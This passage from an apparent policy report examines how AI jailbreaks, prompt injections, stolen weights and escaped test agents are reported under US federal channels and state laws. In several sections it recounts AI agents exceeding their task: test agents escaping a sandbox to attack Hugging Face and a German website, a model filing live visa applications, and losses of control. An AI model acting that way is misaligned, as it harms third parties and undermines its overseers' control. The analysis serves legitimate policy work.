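
A developer may also have promised the researcher confidentiality. OpenAI tells people who report flaws in its products that it won't disclose their reports outside the company and relevant partners. A state office may not count as a partner, but such a promise can't override a statute. The developer could usually leave the researcher's name out of its report.

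### One flaw in three developers' models

Suppose in 2027 a researcher finds a prompt injection that works on models from three developers, A, B and C. On day 0 she reports it to all three and says she will publish on day 90. On day 20, a Monday, Developer A finds in its logs that criminals have used the method against a bank's AI assistant, and warns the bank. By noon the bank has confirmed that the criminals copied 400,000 customers' files, which include Social Security numbers. The bank has a New York charter and a listed parent company, and many of the customers live in New York and California. Suppose also that CIRCIA's rule is in force as CISA proposed it.

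| Day | What happens or falls due | Who learns of it | What they learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher's report | Developers A, B and C | The full method |
| 20 | The bank confirms the theft | The bank and Developer A | The theft; Developer A also knows the method |
| 20–21 | The bank tells its federal regulator | The regulator | The theft, with few details |
| 23 | The bank's reports to DFS and CISA | Both agencies | The theft, and the method if the bank knows it |
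| 24 | CISA shares the report, if it received it on day 23 | Other federal agencies | What the bank told CISA |
| 30 | The parent's Form 8-K, if it decides on day 24 that the theft is material | The public | The theft and its likely cost |
| 50 | Last day for letters to customers and notices to New York offices | 400,000 people and the state | The theft and the data taken |
| 65 | Sample letter to California's Attorney General, if the letters went out on day 50 | The Attorney General | The same |
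| 90 | The researcher publishes | Everyone | The full method |

The state AI laws require no report, because the theft injured no one and caused far too little damage to qualify. If the attack had also been a critical safety incident, and Developer A had known that on day 20, its deadlines would have been the same as in the earlier hospital example.

No rule in the table requires Developer A or the bank to tell Developers B and C that criminals are using the flaw, or requires anyone to tell the researcher. If she knew, she could follow the practice for exploited flaws and publish around day 27 or day 34. Otherwise she may stay silent until day 90, as she promised, and the other two developers may keep treating the repair as routine. CISA must warn others who may be at risk, but it can connect the theft to the other models only if a report contains enough detail.

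### Where the secret is most likely to escape

Some criminals already know the method, so the embargo now protects only against people who don't. The bank never agreed to the embargo and may not know it exists. If Developer A explains the method to help the bank investigate, the bank may have to include the explanation in its updates to DFS and CISA. Developer A should tell the bank about the embargo at the same time, and the bank can mark the technical part of its reports as sensitive.

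The Form 8-K on day 30 is probably the most dangerous of the mandatory disclosures. Even if it omits the method, attackers will learn from it that a particular bank's AI assistant leaked files. They could then experiment on similar assistants, including those that run on the other developers' models. The letters on day 50 add little useful information for attackers once the filing is public.

A repair could reveal the method earlier. If Developer C publishes its model's weights, its customers have to download the repaired version, and attackers can compare it with the original. Developer A runs its model on its own servers, so it can change its filters without distributing anything, though criminals will notice when the method stops working. Ideally all three would release their fixes on the same day, but after day 20, Developer A can't reasonably leave its customers exposed while it waits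 for the others.

### The case against telling governments early

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to send authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. Cybersecurity experts opposed a draft of this requirement in an open letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023). They feared that dozens of agencies would hold an up-to-date list of unrepaired flaws, which intelligence services could misuse and hackers could steal. They also argued that a skilled person can reconstruct a flaw just from knowing it exists, and that makers might become less willing to take reports from researchers if each one triggered government notices.

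The size of such a list would depend on what the law covered. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in open-source software to its maintainers and knew of fixes for 629, about 12%. If companies had to report every unrepaired flaw, an agency could soon hold thousands of reports. A rule limited to exploited flaws would produce far fewer.

Writing reports also takes time away from repairs. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that the shorter publication deadlines could make software maintainers "burn out and give up". He was discussing publication, but reporting would add work for the same people. That work would be a heavy burden for a volunteer who maintains free software, but a much lighter one for a frontier developer with a legal department.

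AI developers also worry that officials may overreact. In June 2026 the US government learned of a possible jailbreak of Fable 5 that affected some cybersecurity tasks. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a related model, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic later reported that many less capable models, including some from other developers, could find the same vulnerabilities. Although Anthropic did this testing itself, the result suggests that a first report should include whether other models can do the same thing. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale so that developers and governments can describe jailbreaks in the same terms.

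### The case for an early warning

Secrecy protects people only while attackers don't know about the flaw, and AI has made that period shorter. Anthropic justified its new deadlines partly by saying that models increasingly find flaws other models have already found. But better models also make early disclosure riskier, because an attacker can do more with a vague hint.

By day 20 in the timeline, however, a warning would help other banks more than it would help the criminals. Without revealing the injection, a regulator could tell banks to stop their assistants from opening more than one customer's files in a session. That advice would protect customers even if the developers took months to repair their models. Financial regulators have made a similar argument in private, objecting to keeping flaws found with Anthropic's Mythos model inside a partner program that excluded most regulators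 (The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*).

Governments can also help fix flaws without ending an embargo. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports while the company was preparing new products, and some led to fixes. But the institute was a technical partner that found the flaws itself, unlike an emergency office receiving a compulsory report.

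### Testing the remedies on the timeline

In a first notice on day 23, the bank could report only that criminals had stolen files through its assistant, that the flaw was still unrepaired, and that details would follow. Existing laws mostly allow this if the bank doesn't yet know the method. If it does, CIRCIA may require it to include the method. A rule that let companies withhold the attack instructions until a fix was ready would protect the embargo, provided that the first notice contained enough for the agency to warn others.

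The experts who wrote to the EU wanted agencies to learn of a flaw only after a remedy became public, and within 72 hours of that. If Developer C needed until day 80 to release a remedy, the agencies might not hear about the flaw in its models until day 83. That delay would be reasonable for a flaw nobody had used, but far too long for one that criminals were using on day 20.

Two postponements by the US Attorney General could move the Form 8-K from day 30 to day 90, the day the researcher publishes. But the bank would still have to write to 400,000 customers by day 50. California and New York let a company delay those letters when law enforcement finds that they would impede a criminal investigation, but not because a flaw has no fix. Unless officials granted both delays, the news would come out by day 50. Delaying the letters would also leave customers unaware that criminals had their Social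 Security numbers, and a letter that doesn't describe the attack method would do little to spread it.

CIRCIA's protections would cover the bank's report on day 23, and federal agencies could use it only for purposes listed in the law, such as defending against cyber threats. This partly meets the experts' demand for a ban on offensive use. The state AI laws have no comparable list. A hacker could still steal a legally protected report, so an agency should not collect an attack method that it doesn't need.

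Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a **clearinghouse**, an independent body that would receive jailbreak reports and notify all affected developers and the relevant government agencies at once, under a limited embargo. On day 20, Developer A could tell the clearinghouse about the attack, and Developers B and C and the researcher could learn of it the same afternoon. None of the other remedies in this section would reliably reach them. The clearinghouse would work only if the developers joined and promised to report exploitation as well as flaws, and if their NDAs allowed the researcher to take part.

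## Where can a model flaw be reported to the federal government voluntarily?

A developer or researcher can report a flaw to the cybersecurity agency CISA if it resembles a software vulnerability. If a test agent has exceeded its instructions, the developer can tell a small center in the Commerce Department. The White House is still designing a third channel. None of these clearly suits a researcher whose jailbreak only produces forbidden text. The main law that protects companies sharing such information expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it.

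| Channel | What it takes | Who sees the report | Known use for AI flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's incident form | Cyberattacks | CISA, which may share it with other agencies | No public count |
| VINCE and Gold Eagle | Vulnerabilities in software | CISA, Carnegie Mellon's coordinators and the product's maker | Public notices about jailbreaks in 2025 |
| Commerce's AI center and the National Security Agency (NSA) | Unintended actions by AI agents, and near misses | Those two agencies | No public count |
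| White House task force | Incidents involving advanced models | Not settled | The process is not finished |

### CISA, VINCE and Gold Eagle

In January 2025 CISA published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook for companies that build or use AI. CISA's partnership with industry wrote it after running two exercises that simulated attacks on AI systems. The playbook lists what to include when sharing information about an attack or a weakness, and it imposes no duties. Stolen weights and an exploited assistant fit it easily because they are cybersecurity problems, but a jailbreak that gets a model to give chemical weapons instructions does not.

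Vulnerabilities go through VINCE, an online system where the finder, the product's maker and the coordinators can discuss a flaw privately before publication. The coordinators have accepted reports of jailbreaks. In January 2025 CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon center, published a notice about a ChatGPT jailbreak called Time Bandit, and in April it published one about two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' models. A researcher who finds the same flaw in several developers' models can therefore use VINCE to reach all of them, unless a nondisclosure agreement forbids it.

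Since July 2026 the government has also had Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for the growing number of software flaws that AI models discover. President Trump ordered its creation in June, and National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* describes participation as voluntary. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), Gold Eagle checks incoming reports and removes duplicates, and reports that meet CISA's disclosure standards become cases in VINCE.

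Gold Eagle covers flaws that AI finds in software, not flaws in the AI itself. If Astra discovers a security flaw in a browser, Gold Eagle covers it. It might also cover a prompt injection that takes over a coding agent, since the agent is software, but it probably doesn't cover a model's tendency to explain toxins.

At the launch, the White House had not said which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day or how it would protect sensitive data (SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026)). The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon now manage it together, but lawyers still list liability and confidentiality among the questions a company should consider before taking part (Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*). Experts told Geller (2026) that the government's promises were overblown but that the program could help organizations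 decide what to repair first (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*).

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for an AI information sharing and analysis center, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Banks, hospitals and other industries have similar centers, where members share warnings about attacks. The AI center does not appear to have opened as of early December 2026. Gold Eagle does some related work, but it processes individual flaws and does not circulate warnings about attacks on AI systems.

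### The Commerce Department's center

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the administration now says "super intelligence" instead of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with its predecessor in 2024. The best public evidence of its work on flaws is of the government reporting them to a company, rather than the reverse. OpenAI said in 2025 that the center had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day.

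On October 16, 2026, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. A control near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

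The agencies want companies to share both kinds of event with CAISSI and the NSA, in addition to any legally required report to CISA (The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). Neither definition requires injury, financial loss or deception. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly qualify, although Cal OES thought it fell below California's threshold. An agent that made an unauthorized payment could qualify too.

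A jailbreak or prompt injection does not qualify, because the agencies treat an agent that follows an attacker as having received instructions. The same applies to a model with a deliberately planted backdoor, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. This helps investigators separate an agent that went wrong on its own from one that somebody tricked, but it leaves a reported jailbreak outside the government's most detailed guidance on AI incidents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISSI's parent, is considering separate guidance on misuse and malfunction (MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*).

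CAISI may also struggle to use the reports it receives. It has a budget of about $10 million a year, has no permanent head, and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that politics could alter or suppress the center's findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring it more money.

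The government might also discover a dangerous capability by testing a model that its developer submits. Trump's June order called for a voluntary system in which developers give the government advanced models for review up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them (Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*).

### The White House task force and the accord

In October Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice version of the form failed to load. The company told the government, and the department processed none of the applications. The Super Intelligence Force, Trump's new AI task force, then said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated"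 (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The force used the word "must", but no statute appears to give it power to collect reports or to fine a company that doesn't report. At its first formal meeting it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and other incidents (Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Hoefer describes the force's interest as wider than the October practices because it includes jailbreaks. The force is therefore the most likely future recipient of jailbreak reports, although nobody has published a form or said whether outsiders could use it.

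By November the task force was emphasizing incentives more than warnings. It discussed progress on national reporting standards for developers, and ways for critical infrastructure companies to report flaws and attacks without fearing legal consequences (CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*). Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* reports, citing Bloomberg, that officials urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) describes these as possible approaches and notes that there is no new legal protection yet. A federal promise of leniency wouldn't bind California's Attorney General.

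A developer's lawyer might also hesitate because a candid report could become evidence. One of the force's three subcommittees handles incident reporting and another handles law enforcement. The force's members include Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which has been preparing possible legal action against AI companies over product safety. The force has not yet explained who may read a report or what they may do with it.

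CISA, which already has reporting systems, has been missing from the administration's public discussions of its AI task force. Experts warned in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) that CISA's absence could make it harder for the task force to work with the companies that run critical infrastructure.

The White House accord that six companies signed on September 29 does not fill this gap. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). On December 3 the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the milestones the White House announced that day commits the companies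 to report incidents to the government.

### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with each other and with the government. Its usual short name is CISA 2015, but it is separate from the agency and from CIRCIA. It creates no duty to share anything. It offers several protections instead:

- Courts must dismiss lawsuits over the sharing itself, if the company followed the Act. Among other things, the company must remove personal information that it knows has no direct connection to the threat.
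- Competitors can exchange indicators without violating antitrust law.
- Federal and state public-records laws do not apply to indicators shared with the government.
- Regulators may not use those indicators to regulate or punish a company's lawful activities.

The protection from lawsuits generally covers a report to the government only if the company uses the Homeland Security process that CISA runs. A developer that emails the details only to CAISI or the NSA probably isn't protected. Sending the indicators through CISA first would be safer, since the Act requires the department to pass them to other agencies, including Commerce, and protects follow-up conversations about them.

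These protections are limited. If a hospital's AI assistant leaks patient records, the Act stops patients from suing the hospital for telling CISA how the attack worked, but they can still sue over the leak. The Act also leaves private contracts in place, so it doesn't release a researcher from a nondisclosure agreement. It protects her for sharing a flaw but doesn't cover breaking into a system to find one.

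Legal protection for sharing has not guaranteed heavy use. The Homeland Security Department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the department's automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022.

### Is a jailbreak a cyber threat indicator?

The Act's definition of an indicator includes information needed to describe a security vulnerability or a method of defeating a security control. A vulnerability is any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. The Act defines a security control as a management, operational or technical control that protects against unauthorized efforts to harm the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an information system or its information.

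A prompt injection that makes an assistant reveal other customers' files fits this definition, because it defeats controls that keep the files confidential. A jailbreak that makes a chatbot explain how to produce a nerve agent fits poorly, because the model's refusal protects people, not the computer or its data. The Act also excludes from "cybersecurity threat" any action that only violates consumer terms of service, which comes close to describing an ordinary jailbreak.

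A jailbreak that makes a model write malicious code is harder to classify. The definition refers to "an information system" and does not require the system to belong to the company using the control, so a developer could argue that training its model to refuse hacking requests protects other people's computers. The opposing view is that a refusal only withholds help from a possible attacker and does not secure anyone's computer. The second view seems closer to the wording, but a court could reasonably choose the first.

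But once criminals use the jailbroken model in an attack, a developer could probably share their prompts, accounts and methods under the Act, because these help describe a cybersecurity threat. Anthropic's evidence about the GTG-1002 espionage campaign would be an example.

| Case | Most suitable federal channel | Would the 2015 Act cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reported jailbreak | VINCE | Doubtful if it only produces forbidden text |
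| Misused model | CISA's incident form | Probably, for details of the attack |
| Exploited assistant | CISA for the theft, VINCE for the flaw | Yes |
| Discovered capability | Voluntary federal testing | Not the capability, but yes for software flaws the model found |
| Stolen weights | CISA's incident form | Yes, for how the thief got in |
| Escaped test agent | CAISSI and the NSA | Partly, for the vulnerabilities the agent used |

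### Two lapses and another deadline

Congress set the 2015 Act to expire after ten years, on September 30, 2025. The Act lapsed during that fall's government shutdown and again in early 2026, and was then extended to September 30, 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). A stopgap funding law approved on September 2 extended it again, to December 11.

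The House has passed a defense bill whose section 1706 would extend the Act through 2035. Thirty-five business associations asked congressional leaders on November 1 to keep that section, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version (MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026)). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech (Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026)). In early December the Act was still in force, and a longer extension did not appear to have become law.

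If the Act lapses again, its protections will continue for information companies have already shared. New sharing wouldn't automatically become illegal, but companies would lose the Act's protection from lawsuits and its antitrust exemption, and many would want a lawyer to check each disclosure. Industry groups told House leaders in July that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally at risk" without the Act.

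### Voluntary reports and mandates

Voluntary channels can cover much more than the mandates do. Anthropic's visa applications injured nobody and cost very little, so state AI laws probably didn't require a report, but the government still heard about them. A company can also share a near miss before anyone has decided whether it meets a legal definition.

Hoefer explains why some companies may be more candid when their reports won't be used against them. A useful report sets out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, and a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same facts. The 2015 Act reduces that risk for reports of cyber threats, and CIRCIA will offer stronger protection for the reports it requires. No comparable protection yet covers a report to CAISI about an agent that misbehaved when no cyber threat was involved.

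The weakness of voluntary reporting is that the company chooses whether and when to report, and how much to say. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says that the voluntary investigations after the Hugging Face break-in produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because of their limited scope. The number of voluntary reports is also hard to compare across companies, because a company that reports ten incidents may have better monitoring than one that reports none.

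The delays can be long. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at a security company notes that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach, and that a false tip an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police on July 18 went undetected for 72 days. A rule requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery would have saved little time in Philadelphia, because Anthropic told the police in early October, within days of finding the tip. Such a rule would help more when a company knows about an incident and waits to report it.

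Mandates also leave companies some discretion, because a developer that decides an event falls below the reporting threshold sends nothing, and the state may never learn of the decision. Still, a developer risks a penalty for wrongly withholding a mandatory report, whereas ignoring CAISI's request risks only the administration's displeasure. A sensible approach would require a short notice of serious events and let engineers give the detailed account, including near misses, through a protected channel.

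## What wording would bring jailbreaks and near misses within the law?

Legislators have already written most of the necessary wording. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have required reports of serious jailbreaks, stolen weights and escaped agents before anyone was hurt, and two California texts came close to requiring the same. Governor Newsom vetoed one California text, and lawmakers narrowed the other and the RAISE Act before they took effect. Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has asked California to widen SB 53 again, but the wording it proposed would still leave out jailbreaks.

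### Three definitions that did not become law

SB 1047 was Senator Scott Wiener's first attempt at a frontier AI law. It passed in August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it the following month. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer to tell the Attorney General within 72 hours about any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways:

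- a model acts on its own "other than at the request of a user";
- someone steals, misuses or accidentally releases the weights, or they escape;
- technical or administrative controls critically fail;
- someone uses the model without authorization to cause or materially enable critical harm.

Critical harm mostly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. An increased risk of such harm was enough, even if no harm occurred.

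New York's legislators borrowed this list with two changes. In AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the June 2025 text, the incident had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", and the last item became simply "unauthorized use of a frontier model". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

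Wiener announced the wider draft of SB 53 on July 9, 2025, in a press release titled *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The draft covered the same four kinds of incident as the final law, but with looser conditions, according to the July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Theft of weights counted even if no one was injured. Loss of control counted if it caused "damage to rights in money or property", with no minimum amount. Deception of the developer counted even if it did not show an increase in catastrophic risk.

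By September the sponsors had tightened all three conditions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that they had narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill, and the state Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless it changed further. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) also attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

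| Case | SB 1047 (2024) | RAISE Act (June 2025) | SB 53 draft (July 2025) | Laws as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported jailbreak | Arguable, if serious | Probably, if serious | No | No |
| Stolen weights | Yes, for a powerful model | Yes, for a powerful model | Yes, for any foundation model | Only after death or injury |
| Escaped test agent | Probably | Probably | Yes, if it damaged property | Usually only after death or injury |

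If the researcher's jailbreak reliably gets expert help with a biological weapon, the failure of the model's safeguards could be critical under SB 1047, because those safeguards are technical controls. But the developer could argue that the weakness had existed since training, so the researcher had revealed a risk without increasing it. New York's wording mostly avoids this problem because a working demonstration is evidence, however old the flaw is. The developer could still reply that it already knew some jailbreaks worked, so one more was no evidence of increased risk. A jailbreak that only made the model write insults would not meet the risk requirement in either bill.

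A researcher who breaks the terms of service uses the model without authorization, but one whom the developer invited to attack it does not, so the item on unauthorized use would not have covered the invited researcher's finding. To be reportable, that finding would have had to count as a failure of controls.

The July draft of SB 53 had the broadest rule on stolen weights of the three bills. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would have excluded the theft of an old model weaker than those anyone can download, since it would hardly increase the risk of a catastrophe. The SB 53 draft had no such test, so an employee who opened a small model's weights without permission would have caused a reportable incident. That rule is probably broader than necessary.

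### Would SB 1047 have covered the Hugging Face break-in?

Wiener told Mission Local in September 2026 that he believed so, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He is probably right about the reporting duty. Until 2027, the bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and OpenAI's newest models very likely exceed both figures. Several of the bill's other duties exempted developers that were only training or reasonably evaluating a model, but the reporting duty did not.

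The break-in also fits two of the four items. The agents were supposed to attack test systems, and nobody asked them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI could say the agents were still pursuing the task it had set, but it could hardly deny that the sandbox had failed.

The remaining question is whether the escape "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm. It seems to have done so while it lasted, because hundreds of agents with their hacking filters switched off were loose on the internet. OpenAI could reply that the agents were looking for test answers and were never close to causing $500 million in damage. The argument over "materially increased" risk in SB 53 is similar, but here the state would not also have had to prove deception. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have made the case easier still, since Hugging Face's costs in dealing with the intrusion were arguably damage to its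 property.

A report in July would have told the state little more than OpenAI soon told the public. Reports in May might have been more valuable. OpenAI detected irregular activity that month and, according to Mission Local, citing Reuters, its agents hijacked a German website. SB 1047's reporting deadline ran from the time a developer had facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. If OpenAI had those facts in May, the Attorney General would have heard about escaping agents weeks before they reached Hugging Face.

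OpenAI might have ignored the duty, though, and the penalty for that was weaker than the bill's reputation suggests. Fines based on the cost of training applied only to violations that caused injury, property harm or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that merely failed to report might have faced a court order but no fine. Under the June 2025 RAISE Act, a developer could have been fined up to $10 million for its first missed report and $30 million after that.

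Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that SB 1047 would also have started setting up mandatory audits. Developers would have had to hire an auditor every year from January 2026, but the first audit would not have had to be finished by July. A spokesperson for Newsom replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Under SB 53, starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the Legislature each year on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so legislators would have to take that up on their own initiative.

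### OpenAI's amendment

OpenAI published its request on August 21, 2026. The request, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models under training or evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

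The word "could" would cover an agent stopped just before it got into another company's files. But the conduct must threaten both security controls and confidential information, so an agent that took over a public website and read nothing private might not qualify. The wording would not cover stolen weights or a reported jailbreak, because neither involves a model attacking a third party during training or evaluation.

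The published wording also requires monitoring but doesn't mention reporting. Unless legislators added the same conduct to the list of critical safety incidents, a developer could detect and record a break-in and still have no duty to tell Cal OES. SB 53 already applies to incidents during training that meet its definition, and OpenAI's proposal would add a duty to look for them. That duty matters because the law's findings describe incident reporting as a way to monitor the "post-deployment impacts" of AI (AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025)), and the summer's break-ins happened before deployment.

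Calvin welcomed this part of the request. According to The Next Web, he thought it was helpful for OpenAI to say that a model can be dangerous before release, because policymakers still find the idea novel. But Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the extra staff and technology would burden newer developers and give OpenAI a protective "moat" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI says its stronger safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

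Kimura's objection is a good one against a monitoring rule that covered small companies, but it is much weaker against a reporting rule, because writing a short account of an escape costs little once a company knows about it. Legislators could also limit the monitoring duty to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as SB 53 does for its safety frameworks.

OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, and no amendment appears to have passed before the session ended on August 31. Changing the definition will therefore take a new bill in the next Legislature.

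### Broader proposals

Arnold and Llerena argue that developers should at least have to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed, which would restore much of the July 2025 draft. Beyond that, they would base the duty to report on which information is most likely to change what the government and the public understand about AI risk. They suggest information that is unexpected, shows advanced ability in fields like biology and hacking, or reveals a safety or security failure.

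This wording would cover more of the six cases than any of the earlier definitions. It would cover a jailbreak that gets weapons help, because that reveals a safety failure. It would also cover a discovered capability, which the three unenacted definitions would normally have missed because a model that performs well on a test has not escaped, misbehaved or been stolen. But "unexpected" is a poor legal test by itself, because a developer that expected dangerous capabilities would have less to report than one that didn't. Legislators could instead refer to the developer's published framework and require a report when a model reaches a danger threshold or when a safeguard the framework relies on fails.

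Arnold and Llerena also want reports to include more. After the Hugging Face break-in, they wanted to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to detect the attack, and whether any harm was continuing. No state asks for any of this on its form. Arnold and Llerena recommend giving agencies power to write rules and investigate, since officials often can't tell which details they need until after an event.

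Other proposals are less specific. On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. Ziosi and colleagues say that one of California's early decisions is which companies to cover, and that the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of their examples is that governments will want reports when models cause serious harm within their borders, which by itself would be close to the present approach. They also expect that the state will have to respond to AI systems that automate AI research, which might never produce an "incident" in the ordinary sense.

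To cover near misses, a state could adopt the federal agencies' October 2026 definition of a control near miss, which would include an agent that broke through one barrier and stopped at the next. That definition excludes jailbreaks, so a legislature that wanted to cover both would need to add something like New York's original wording on failures of technical controls.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers some near misses, but not a researcher's jailbreak by itself. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It uses the Act's definition of a serious incident, which is an event that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. Deadlines for a first report range from two days for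 critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Developers also have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out of the developer's systems. A theft of weights is therefore reportable even if it has injured nobody. The Act presumes that its stricter duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

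### Three objections to a wider duty

A wider definition could bring officials more trivial reports than they can handle, because testers find jailbreaks so often. The earlier bills addressed this with risk tests that would have excluded most jailbreaks. Arnold and Llerena add that developers could report less urgent events periodically, and that an agency with rulemaking power could stop requiring reports of event types it already understood well. Serious safeguard failures would fit well in the quarterly summaries that large developers must send to all three states, although those summaries now cover only risks from internal use.

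One problem with the risk test is that the developer applies it. A company facing a $10 million penalty might report everything to be safe, while one facing a small penalty might report nothing. Still, the known figures do not suggest that the most serious events would produce too many reports to handle. OpenAI told California's Attorney General about more than 80 losses of control in testing, and an office could read that many short reports.

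The second objection is that a wider duty would punish developers who test thoroughly. Suppose one company attacks its own model for three months and finds twelve serious bypasses, while a competitor tests for a week and finds one. The careful company would file twelve times as many reports and look more dangerous. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymize and combine their reports. They also recommend minimum testing requirements, so that no company can avoid reports by testing less.

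Combining reports would remove much of the embarrassment but make it harder for an official to follow up a particular flaw. Requiring minimum testing would solve more of the problem but face much more political opposition. SB 1047 would have required developers to assess their models and record the tests, but Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 lets companies choose their own thresholds and tests. Without mandating tests, a legislature could exempt what testers set out to find and require reports only when a model goes beyond the limits of the test. That would exempt the twelve bypasses but not the Hugging Face break-in. However, a jailbreak would then be reportable if an outsider found it but not if the developer's own testers did, which is hard to justify when the flaw is the same.

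The most serious objection to reporting jailbreaks in particular is that the reports could leak. If a researcher has told only the developer, a detailed report to the state creates another copy of a secret that might otherwise never get out. Arnold and Llerena accept that such worries are real, but they want reports shared more widely, with federal agencies, allied governments and companies that have the same weakness, under clear confidentiality rules. Where fast reporting would interfere with a repair, they would accept a simple notice first and a full account after the event is over, or sooner if officials ask.

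If a company reports only that "a reliable bypass exists for biological weapons requests in this model, and we have no fix yet", officials have what they need to ask questions, and a thief who obtained the report would learn very little. The reply to the leak objection is therefore convincing if the law limits what the first report must contain, but not if legislators widen the definition and also require a more detailed report.

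### Federal law could replace the state duties

Under section 22757.13 of SB 53, Cal OES may already designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that aims to address catastrophic risk and whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. Meeting that standard satisfies California's reporting duty, and failing to meet it violates SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought this might lay the groundwork for a national reporting standard.

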